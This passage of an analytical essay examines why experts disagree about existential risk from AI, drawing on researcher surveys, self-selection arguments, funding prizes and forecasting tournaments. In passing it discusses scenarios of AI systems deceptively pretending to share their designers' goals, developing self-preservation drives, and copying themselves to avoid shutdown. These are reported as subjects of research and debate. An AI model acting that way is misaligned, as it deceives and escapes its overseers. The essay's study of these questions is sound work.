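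Part of the difference comes from the time frame people have in mind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Each of the 272 experts chose the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities in AI systems, the leading item closest to the AI risk argument, got 21.6%.

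No risk was picked by even a third of the panel. The question only covered the period to 2030, so somebody who expects human-level machines in the 2040s would have had little reason to pick a machine takeover. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, reproduces the experts' Delphi estimates of the chance that each risk causes severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if business continues as usual. The estimate was 50% for weapons and cyberattacks and 52% for false information. Severe harm can fall far short of extinction, but the figures show that a person who doesn't put extinction first may still be very worried about AI.

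The best evidence for a sceptical majority comes from the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey of natural language processing researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite. Respondents had to say whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed while 64% disagreed. This was a yes-or-no question, so a person who gave such an event a 3% chance could reasonably have answered either way. Only 327 people took part out of a target population of 6,323, and they answered before ChatGPT came out. Still, it seems unlikely that 64% would have rejected even the plausibility of such a catastrophe if the whole field were privately alarmed.

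Other results suggest that the typical respondent is hopeful but has a serious reservation. In the 2023 AI Impacts round, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level machines were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists with a response rate of 8%, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits and fewer than 10% were sceptical.

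Researchers can also think that the risk is real and that most talk about it is silly. In the 2023 survey, 55% of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. In the same survey, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The two percentages add up to 113%, so if they describe the same population, at least 13% of it holds both opinions.

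### What their silence cannot mean

The surveys don't support the idea that most quiet researchers accept the strong arguments but are afraid to say so. In 2024, 74% of respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment below 25%, far below the near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A majority of everyone invited could have put the chance at 25% or more only if the less worried researchers replied at nearly three times the rate of the more worried ones.

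Their answers on particular steps of the argument are also mixed. In the 2023 round, the median respondent gave a version of the argument about recursive self-improvement about an even chance of being broadly correct. Of those who answered a question about Stuart Russell's warning that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents didn't generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Respondents also rated eleven traits that leading AI systems might have by 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only one the median respondent thought less likely than not. Thorstad attacks that step of Carlsmith's argument, and his doubt seems to be common among people who have never written about it.

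The surveys also count against the opposite view, which Karnofsky and Krueger once assumed, that the quiet majority knows the argument is bad and can't be bothered to say so. If nine in ten researchers actually put the risk below 10%, the others would have to have replied more than nine times as readily to produce the survey results, even though the invitation didn't mention risk. The language researchers' answers show that outright rejection was common in at least one subfield in 2022, but not that the people who rejected the idea had found a flaw in the argument for it.

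More recent evidence is thin. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian site Playtech.ro, describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system could be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% said it wasn't plausible at all. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. These figures follow the same pattern as the earlier ones, but they deserve little weight on their own because it's unclear how Cybernews chose the researchers, and the poll came weeks after Coxon's warning had filled the news.

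A researcher who has had a few conversations about AI catastrophe and gives it a 5% or 10% chance has little to publish for or against the risk arguments. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. A detailed rebuttal would most likely have to come from that small group. Yet AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave risk estimates that were similar to other respondents' or somewhat higher. If many of them had quietly found a decisive flaw in the arguments, their estimates should have been lower. But the comparison can't show how studying the arguments changes a person's opinion, because people who find them worrying are also more likely to keep thinking about them.

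## How does self-selection shape the apparent balance of arguments?

A newcomer who looks up AI risk will find a far larger share of worried authors than in surveys of researchers. Part of the reason is self-selection, in which a group's views differ from those of the wider population because its members chose to join. Researchers choose whether to write about AI risk, and most of those who do have already decided that the subject deserves their time.

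In a 2023 post about his unease with very high estimates of the risk, the forecaster Nuño Sempere said he thought a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments for the danger, while no community had put the same effort into looking for arguments against it. He still put the chance of catastrophe at around 10%. He also admitted that he was partly reacting to his own imperfect picture of the community between 2016 and 2019, and that nobody might still hold the views he was reacting to.

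### Entering, staying and searching

Selection begins with who enters the field. Sempere quotes a colleague in his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who said that someone whose first reaction is that the risk can't exceed one in a million will probably do something else rather than spend years as a dissident in the field. The colleague's examples of people "bouncing off" were neuroscientists who doubt that making today's systems bigger will produce the relevant abilities, engineers who find progress slow, and policy experts who expect AI to be basically safe by default.

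These people's objections would be worth reading. The colleague conceded that if you pressed them for reasons, the reasons probably wouldn't be that strong, and believers would have good replies. But if they had to work on their case for years, it might be much more competitive. The objections Gates collected in hour-long interviews are reasons people gave on the spot, so believers' ability to answer them is weak evidence about how good the sceptical case could become.

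Selection also affects who stays in the field, because people who grow more worried have a reason to remain, while those who come to doubt its premises have a reason to leave or keep quiet. Sempere felt social pressure in his circle to fully accept Nate Soares's argument that Carlsmith's step-by-step method is biased towards low estimates, though he would have preferred to give some weight to Carlsmith's method too. Even the people the field counts as sceptics, such as Garfinkel and Rohin Shah, think AI is a very big deal, as the colleague noted.

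Sempere also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, often come to think the risk is higher. He blames social incentives, and says that isolating people from their normal lives makes them more likely to agree with you whether or not you are right. That is true, but people who move there also meet the engineers who build the systems and hear the strongest versions of the arguments, so we can't tell from this pattern which influence changes their minds.

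Finally, people are selective about which arguments they look for and pass on. Believers in AI risk write long lists of common objections with a reply to each. Samotsvety's members compared this with Christian apologists, libertarians and Marxists, who all sincerely feel that they have answered the usual objections and that their opponents don't know the answers.

Some believers in AI risk say that every newcomer rejects their theory for different reasons, so they can persuade people, but only one at a time. Their success doesn't show that the objections fail, because each newcomer arrives with one or two objections and faces someone who has spent years preparing replies. The believer would win most of these conversations even if the objections together outweighed the case for AI risk. Sempere would rather collect the evidence on both sides and weigh it all at once.

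### A thousand readers

Suppose that 1,000 people read the AI risk argument and it convinces 100 of them. Of the convinced, 20% write something about it, and of the unconvinced, 1% do. The result is 20 texts for the argument and 9 against, so 69% of the texts defend a view that 10% of the readers hold. In odds form:

odds among texts = odds among readers × (writing rate of the convinced / writing rate of the unconvinced)

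One reader is convinced for every nine who are not, but convinced readers are 20 times as likely to write, so the odds among authors are 20 to 9 in favour. Later stages of selection multiply these odds again. Suppose that after a few years half of the convinced authors are still writing but only a fifth of the unconvinced, and that people then recommend the remaining texts in favour twice as often as those against.

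| Stage | Odds in favour | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who read the argument | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Those who wrote something | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| Those still writing a few years later | 50 to 9 | 85% |
| What people recommend to a newcomer | 100 to 9 | 92% |

These rates are invented, but none of them depends on anyone being dishonest or unreasonable. A newcomer at the end of the process could easily think that the unconvinced are a fringe.

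The number of careful readers an argument convinces is some evidence of whether it is sound, but a newcomer can't work out that number from the texts for and against it without knowing how likely each side is to write. Suppose an argument convinces 300 of 1,000 careful readers, and 20% of those it convinces write about it, compared with 1% of the rest. That gives 60 texts for the argument and 7 against, or about 90% in favour. An argument that convinced only 100 of the 1,000 would produce the same balance if those 100 were 77 times as likely to write as the rest.

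Selection can also favour the sceptics, since a columnist can write in an afternoon that the fear of AI is overblown. Someone who reads only LessWrong and someone who reads only opinion pages may therefore get opposite impressions of which side is winning.

### Two worried groups

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

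The organisers warn that the group probably leans towards people who had already concluded that these risks need dedicated attention. Selection alone could produce the group's median of about 25%. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, about half of the researchers who gave at least 10% also gave at least 25%, so a summit of ordinary researchers selected only for putting the risk at 10% or more would have about the same median. The surveys worded their questions differently, and a few of the leaders may have been below 10%, so the match is partly luck. Still, the leaders' median can be explained without supposing that they know something other researchers don't.

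Some readers of the results objected to how the organisers chose the group. One said the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas, given them memos by central members of that cluster, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before they engaged with the memos. Another reader pointed out that self-described AI ethicists who worry about present harms and don't expect powerful AI soon are unlikely to attend such a summit. A third compared the results with a forecasting tournament in which domain experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent prediction records) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Leaving out seven people who said exactly zero, the answers ran from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Extinction is a narrower outcome than disempowerment,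 so the tournament's answers should be lower than the summit's, but nobody at the summit was near the bottom of the tournament's range.

A selected group can still disagree on many things. The leaders' estimates ran from 5% to 95%, and on average they leaned slightly against spending more on the risk of AI systems with the wrong goals taking over, the central worry of the AI risk argument. Of the leaders, 73% wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power.

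The audience at Harvard was even more worried, with a median estimate between 40% and 60%, compared with the researchers' 5%. They had come in March 2026 to hear Soares talk about his and Yudkowsky's book, and gave their estimates before he spoke. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, acknowledges that people who attend a lecture with such a provocative title are probably self-selected. The question also asked the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers.

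Another question in the same study, worded as in other polls, was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates who took a survey in 2024. The undergraduates aren't a perfect comparison, because most of the audience worked outside universities or had retired, and AI had improved a great deal in the meantime. But a gap of more than fifty points with students at the same university is hard to explain without self-selection.

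### A survey of 111 experts

If people who know the arguments are more worried, either the arguments persuaded them or they were already worried and sought the arguments out. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) presents evidence on this question.

Field emailed 1,090 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, and about 10% responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS. Field also wrote to about 100 PhD students, some LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme that Field was taking part in. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge programme.

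Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage, and rated the statements again. Field drew up the statements by having a language model extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews. Answers to five of the statements tended to go together in two clusters.

| Statement (shortened) | Share who agreed | Cluster |
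|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | Controllable tool |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | Controllable tool |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | Controllable tool |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | Uncontrollable agent |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Uncontrollable agent |

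People with the "tool" view also tended to want more powerful AI sooner. The clusters resemble the two sides of the old argument between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky over tool AI, which most people who now hold these views have probably never read. The evidence for what Field calls two distinct worldviews is a set of correlations between answers, many of them modest, and it doesn't show that experts divide into two camps. At least 20% of respondents must have agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, since the shares agreeing with each statement add up to 120%.

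Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Among academics, the share was 70%. For the alignment problem, it was 33% of all respondents. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. Experts often don't know technical terms from outside their own specialty. More than 40% of respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning courses. And 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, so some of them evidently accepted much of the idea of instrumental convergence without being familiar with the term.

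The respondents who knew least about AI safety concepts were the least worried. The better people knew the term "instrumental convergence", the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Of those who knew the term well, 29% thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

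Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with its premises. But a correlation of −0.23 is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and the safety researchers may account for most of the correlation. On the five-point scale for whether the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.6 and academics averaged 3.3. If the safety researchers also knew the term about two standard deviations better than everyone else, which seems plausible for people in a safety programme, they alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, even with no link between familiarity and scepticism among the other 91%.

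The reading task tested more directly whether arguments change minds. Each person read one of four randomly assigned passages: Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about other technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the three warnings did not clearly shift opinions more than the magazine article did.

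Field thinks this resistance to change supports the idea of robust worldviews. The evidence is weak, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Comparing two groups of that size after the reading would reliably detect only a difference of about a full point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but a passage that takes under five minutes to read would still need to have a large effect for us to detect it. The task makes it unlikely that one short text converts experts in large numbers, but it doesn't show what a month of reading would do.

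Some respondents explained what they disliked about their passage. One objected to extrapolating trends, writing that by the same logic Moore's law would eventually give us transistors smaller than the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect current theories to fail. Another had read about such extrapolations before and thought many essays had already dealt with them. These objections would otherwise have gone unrecorded, and no respondent developed one into a detailed rebuttal.

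### Does knowledge create concern?

Knowledge and concern should go together whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worry makes people learn the arguments. Teaching people the arguments should raise their estimates of the risk in the first case but have little effect in the second.

The Harvard study gives some support to each idea. Before the event, people who knew more about the arguments were not significantly more worried than people who knew less. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge creates concern, because everyone in the room had chosen to be there. Newcomers may attend such a lecture only if they are already worried, while people who know the subject well may attend out of professional interest. In that case, the audience would show no link between knowledge and concern even if one existed among people in general.

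After about an hour of talk and discussion, nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered it. So hearing the argument seems to worry newcomers, at least that evening. Some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous and the moderator raised counterarguments. The experts had presumably heard most of it before. After the event, people who had known more beforehand tended to give lower estimates than the newcomers, which is evidence against the idea that more knowledge always means more concern.

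Gates's interviews and the AI Impacts surveys also found at most a weak link between knowledge and concern.

Selection and persuasion probably both contribute to Field's correlation, but I expect selection to explain more of it. Someone who hears a two-minute version of the argument, finds it silly and stops reading won't learn what "instrumental convergence" means, and will appear in a survey as both unworried and unfamiliar. Their unfamiliarity is then a result of their scepticism. That doesn't make the scepticism well founded, since two minutes is not long enough to judge the argument. Separating the two explanations properly would require paying randomly chosen researchers to spend several weeks on the best arguments from both sides, then comparing their views with those of researchers who hadn't.

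### The case of philosophy of religion

Philosophers have argued for years about a similar pattern in their own profession, where philosophers of religion are far more likely than others to believe in God. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) lists earlier surveys in which 60% to 73% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 12% to 24% of other philosophers.

Some believers take this as evidence for God. The blog What's Wrong with the World (2009) argued that philosophers who have studied the arguments in depth understand them best and are much more likely to accept theism, so most other philosophers are more confident in atheism than they should be. It added that even the atheist philosopher Quentin Smith thought most of his fellow naturalists held their view without justification. Field's suggestion that AI experts are sceptical because they don't know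 the safety literature is nearly the same argument. Anyone who accepts it about AI but rejects it about God needs to explain how the two cases differ.

The blogger exapologist (2012) reports that when philosophers debated whether outsiders should defer to these specialists, the main reply was that self-selection, motivated reasoning and confirmation bias explain why so many of them are believers. On this account, believers enter the field because they already believe, and then judge the arguments generously. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that selection effects also shape the mostly atheist profession as a whole, so its majority view isn't a neutral standard either.

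De Cruz asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had chosen the field and whether their beliefs had changed. The most common reason was religious identity or experience (36%), followed by philosophical interest (33%). Only 7% mentioned spreading or defending their views. Twelve percent had gone from belief to unbelief or agnosticism, and 9% had gone the other way.

We can use De Cruz's figures to estimate what these people believed before they changed their minds. Eleven of the 85 current theists had once been atheists or agnostics, and 12 of the 33 current atheists and agnostics had once been religious. Undoing those conversions gives about 86 believers, nearly the same as now, so studying the arguments seems to have added nothing to the believers' majority. However, De Cruz relied on people's own memories and reached only those still in the field, so someone who lost their faith and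 moved to the philosophy of physics wouldn't appear.

Many philosophers of religion were religious, often from childhood, before they encountered the arguments for their faith. Most people who worry about AI, by contrast, took up the view as adults, and some of them, like Karnofsky, had argued against parts of it. If an argument persuades people who had no prior attachment to its conclusion, that is at least some evidence in its favour.

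Among De Cruz's respondents, 18% were atheists, but the AI safety leaders had no such dissenting minority, at least among the 59 who shared their answers. This difference counts against the AI safety leaders. Philosophers who think theism is false can have a career in the philosophy of religion, and one atheist told De Cruz that the weaker quality of work in the field left more obvious things to say. Theists there have to face opponents who know the literature as well as they do.

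### Doesn't every specialist think their subject matters?

Believers in AI risk can fairly reply that people who study any subject tend to think it is important, as volcanologists do about volcanoes, and we don't hold that against them. Nearly all evolutionary biologists accept evolution, and Sempere's colleague recalled that defenders of evolution had also collected ready-made replies to creationists' objections. Those defenders were right. A self-selected group can be correct, so showing that it is selected does not refute its arguments.

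The reply works against anyone who dismisses AI risk because worried people wrote most of the literature. But it doesn't make the literature's imbalance evidence that they are right, because a group of specialists would produce a lopsided literature whether its view was right or wrong. The case for evolution rests on fossils, genes and predictions that came true, and someone could assess it just as well without counting the books on each side.

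What people must believe to join a field also matters. A volcanologist must think volcanoes are worth studying, but needn't have any opinion on whether a particular one will erupt this century. Someone who works on existential risk from AI usually has to think the risk is substantial, which is much of what the argument is supposed to prove. They don't have to think catastrophe is likely, as the spread of the leaders' answers shows. Selection therefore better explains why almost nobody in the field puts the risk at one in a million than why some put it at 90%.

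The Samotsvety colleague suggested looking at how people's views change as they become better informed, and whether one side seems to reason better in general. This is more useful than counting texts, but it requires following people who leave as well as those who stay. It also requires sceptics who have put in as much work as the believers, and someone who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to spend years on it unless somebody pays them.

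## Does money explain the imbalance?

Money explains part of the imbalance. Philanthropists have paid people to work on the AI risk argument full time, while very few people have been paid to answer it. But funding seems to affect how much people write more than what they believe. The best evidence comes from a few cases in which these philanthropists offered to pay people to argue against them.

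### What each side's money buys

The best-known of these funders is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which Karnofsky helped found. Another was the Future Fund, which got most of its money from the creator of a cryptocurrency exchange, according to Daily Nous' *Change Their Minds, Win Money* (2022). Nick Beckstead, who worked there, wrote in September 2022 that better answers about AI could change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars or more. He also acknowledged that outsiders might distrust the judgement of people who had already spent tens of millions on the subject.

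Much of this money pays for long reports on particular steps of the argument. When Beckstead explained his estimates, he cited Carlsmith on power-seeking AI and reports by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson on when advanced AI might arrive. He said he cited Open Philanthropy's reports heavily because he knew them well and thought they were very good. One funder's view therefore rested largely on another's research, so a newcomer who treats the two as independent endorsements is counting the same work twice.

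The money on the other side may well add up to more, but it pays for different things. AI companies lobby legislators, and Leading the Future, a political committee backed by AI investors and executives, supports candidates who oppose strict regulation. They need to persuade a legislator that a bill would eliminate jobs or help China, which they can do without mentioning Carlsmith's six steps. The Future Vision XPRIZE, a $3.5 million Google-backed competition, pays for science fiction films about a good future. An optimistic film might make people less afraid, but it does not show which step of the risk argument fails.

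University salaries are the most likely funding for detailed rebuttals, and they paid for Thorstad's. But a university pays a philosopher the same salary to write about Kant, so the salary gives no particular incentive to write about AI. Comparing the two sides' total spending would therefore be misleading. For example, a political committee could double its advertising budget without funding another detailed rebuttal.

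### A prize for changing a funder's mind

The Future Fund offered to pay anyone whose published analysis changed its probabilities by a set amount. The starting figures were Beckstead's own.

| Question | Starting estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, will loss of control end or drastically curtail humanity's future? | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
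| Will AGI arrive by 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2100? | 60% | 30% | no such prize |

There was also $200,000 for a critique good enough to become the standard one. Beckstead named three earlier works that might have qualified, by Hanson (2011), Karnofsky (2012) and Garfinkel (2021). That's a short list from someone who had spent years on the subject, and it fits Nielsen's experience of finding little.

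The fund said it offered such large sums partly to test one explanation for the lack of detailed rebuttals. Some people say the errors in speculation about AI are obvious to experts "who can't be bothered to seriously engage", and Beckstead hoped the prizes would show whether that was true.

The test had flaws, some of which Beckstead anticipated. If an entry persuaded the judges, they would have to admit they had been wrong, so he arranged for a separate panel of superforecasters who could recommend prizes the fund had failed to award. But the fund didn't promise to read every entry. Beckstead expected that an entry that won one of the large prizes would first attract a lot of positive attention or be pointed out by someone the fund trusted, which might never happen for an outsider without friends in the community. The fund also wanted arguments for specific probabilities, which would put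 off critics who, like Tim van Erven, think such numbers are baseless speculation.

Even so, a prize ought to help with the volunteer's dilemma, because only the person who writes the rebuttal can win it. Suppose that each expert expects to win w on average by publishing. The probability that all N experts stay silent is then

q^N = ((c − w)/b)^(N/(N−1))

as long as w is smaller than the cost c. With ten experts and a cost of half the benefit b, nobody writes 46% of the time if there is no prize. If expected winnings cover half the cost, that falls to 21%, and if they cover all of it, somebody always writes. Silence after a generous, trusted prize would therefore be much better evidence for the risk argument than silence without one.

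FTX, the exchange behind the Future Fund, went bankrupt in November 2022, before the prize had closed, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note to his announcement saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid. The prize did get at least one person to work on the question, an entrant who asked on a forum *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced* and who had already spent a couple of weeks on the arguments and planned to spend another five. But because the funding disappeared before the prize closed, the lack of a million-dollar rebuttal doesn't show whether the money would have produced one.

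### The entries that won in 2023

The following year Open Philanthropy (2023) held a smaller successor contest, with $225,000 for six winners. It drew 135 entries (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*), so the prize money averaged about $1,700 per entry, far too little to pay for seven weeks of professional work. The contest could reward people who already cared about the question, but it was unlikely to attract a busy professor who thought the question silly.

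One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to an essay by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued from interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich soon, or to kill everyone, they would see less point in saving, and interest rates would be higher than they were. They concluded that investors didn't expect either outcome within thirty years. This is itself an argument from silence, and it is good to the extent that investors have thought about the question and stand to lose money if they are wrong. But it is about when advanced AI will arrive, and it doesn't identify a faulty step in the argument that such AI would be dangerous.

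The other first prize went to Quintin Pope, co-developer of shard theory, for his answer to the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new tasks but its good behaviour doesn't. People who expect this often point to human evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception. Pope replied that evolution shaped how brains learn, and that human abilities grew rapidly once people began to pass on knowledge through culture. AI developers already train their systems directly on that knowledge, so he saw no reason to expect a similar jump.

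David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing against the idea that a system might pretend to share its designers' goals until it was free to pursue its own. He thought a system would probably learn what its designers wanted before it developed the long-term aims and awareness of its own situation needed to deceive them. Michael Cohen won $25,000 for arguing that systems trained to imitate people are probably safe. His argument does not rule out danger from systems trained in other ways.

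The remaining two winners wrote about how to estimate the risk. Zach Freitas-Groff, who won $37,500, based his starting probabilities on how often comparable things had happened before. Alex Bates, who won $25,000, allowed for uncertainty about each probability in a chain like Carlsmith's. Suppose there are two independent steps, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The chance that both happen is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, so in three cases out of four the risk is below 10%. But the average is still 25%, the same as if each step had been 50% likely. Bates's approach therefore gives more support for thinking the risk is probably low than for thinking it is low on average, and a funder would normally use the average.

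Pope, Wheaton and Cohen each addressed a particular claim about how AI systems would come to have dangerous goals, and their essays come closest to detailed rebuttals. It is hard to know how many of the 135 entries existed because of the money, since Open Philanthropy hoped that people who had started work for the Future Fund's prize would submit it. Some entries weren't sceptical at all. The list in EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* includes both *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* and *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*

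Schukraft wrote that the judges found some of the winning essays' arguments much more compelling than others, and that they sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. In a comment posted after the results, under Open Philanthropy's announcement (2023), he said he wouldn't interpret the entries as having moved the judges' views "a ton". He added that the contest was looking for the best challenges to those views, so the winners were naturally more sceptical than the judges. That explains the disagreement, but not why the best challenges the judges could find made so little difference. The essays may have been weak, the judges may have already heard most of the arguments, or people whose work depends on a belief may be hard to persuade. The contest gives no way of telling these explanations apart.

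Open Philanthropy gave its largest rewards to the Forecasting Research Institute, which mainly collected other people's estimates and their reasons for them. It awarded the institute $75,000 for a 2022 tournament that Schukraft called the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI, and it had already recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research. The $6.3 million is 28 times the prize money for the six essays.

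### Four months of trying to persuade

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and asked 172 questions of 169 people, who were either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that participants could earn bonuses if they wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. They therefore had a financial incentive to change people's minds.

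The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if people were weighing evidence carefully, but less so if people look for confirmation when nobody will be able to check their forecasts for decades. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

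The payments didn't guarantee much engagement. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled that a single forecast took about 90 minutes, others' comments often arrived more than a week later, and most people's notes seemed hasty. Another reader quoted the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so the expert group had some of the same self-selection that affects the wider literature.

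According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress, and experts had given 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance. These results count against the sceptical side's judgement of how fast AI would improve. But across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how large they thought the long-term risks were.

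### Eight weeks of paid argument

Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, that many of the tournament's participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that two months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023, funded by Open Philanthropy, that was partly meant to test such objections.

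Twenty-two people who disagreed strongly about AI risk took part. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The eleven "concerned" participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff. Everyone could be paid hourly for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned AI risk experts from organisations including DeepMind. Pairs from opposite sides held about 35 hour-long moderated video calls, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

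| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours worked | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean estimate at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean estimate at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The estimates are for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The sceptics hardly moved as a group, since their median went up slightly and their mean went down. Five raised their estimates for substantive reasons and four lowered them. Among the concerned participants, six lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one clearly credited better information about a point in the debate, which was how often other species had gone extinct after humans arose.

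The sceptics worked more than twice as many hours as the people they were arguing with. This shows that some people who had never published a long reply to the risk argument would spend two working weeks on it when asked and paid. It doesn't show that every sceptic would work as hard if paid, because these sceptics had extra reading to do and superforecasters are probably unusually diligent.

The sceptics gave their reasons mostly as short answers in a survey at the end, which is still far from a detailed rebuttal. They said that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples, and that there isn't enough evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people. They also thought people would probably solve the alignment problem and that 2100 was too soon. The point about evidence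 is close to Thorstad's. When the researchers asked concerned participants for the other side's best arguments, they gave a very similar list, and the sceptics could summarise the concerned side's case about as well. This counts against the view that sceptics are unconvinced only because they don't know the arguments.

Some of the disagreement came from the definition. An "existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. This excluded a permanent loss of control to machines that left people alive and fed, which would count under the risk argument. The sceptics were also much more worried about later centuries than about this one. They gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, and the concerned participants gave 40%. Both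 groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the concerned participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this in 2450.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the gap reflects deeper differences in outlook. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Sceptics tended to say they would respond to demonstrations rather than theory. One of the most useful questions the groups identified was whether evaluators such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find by 2030 that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about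 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

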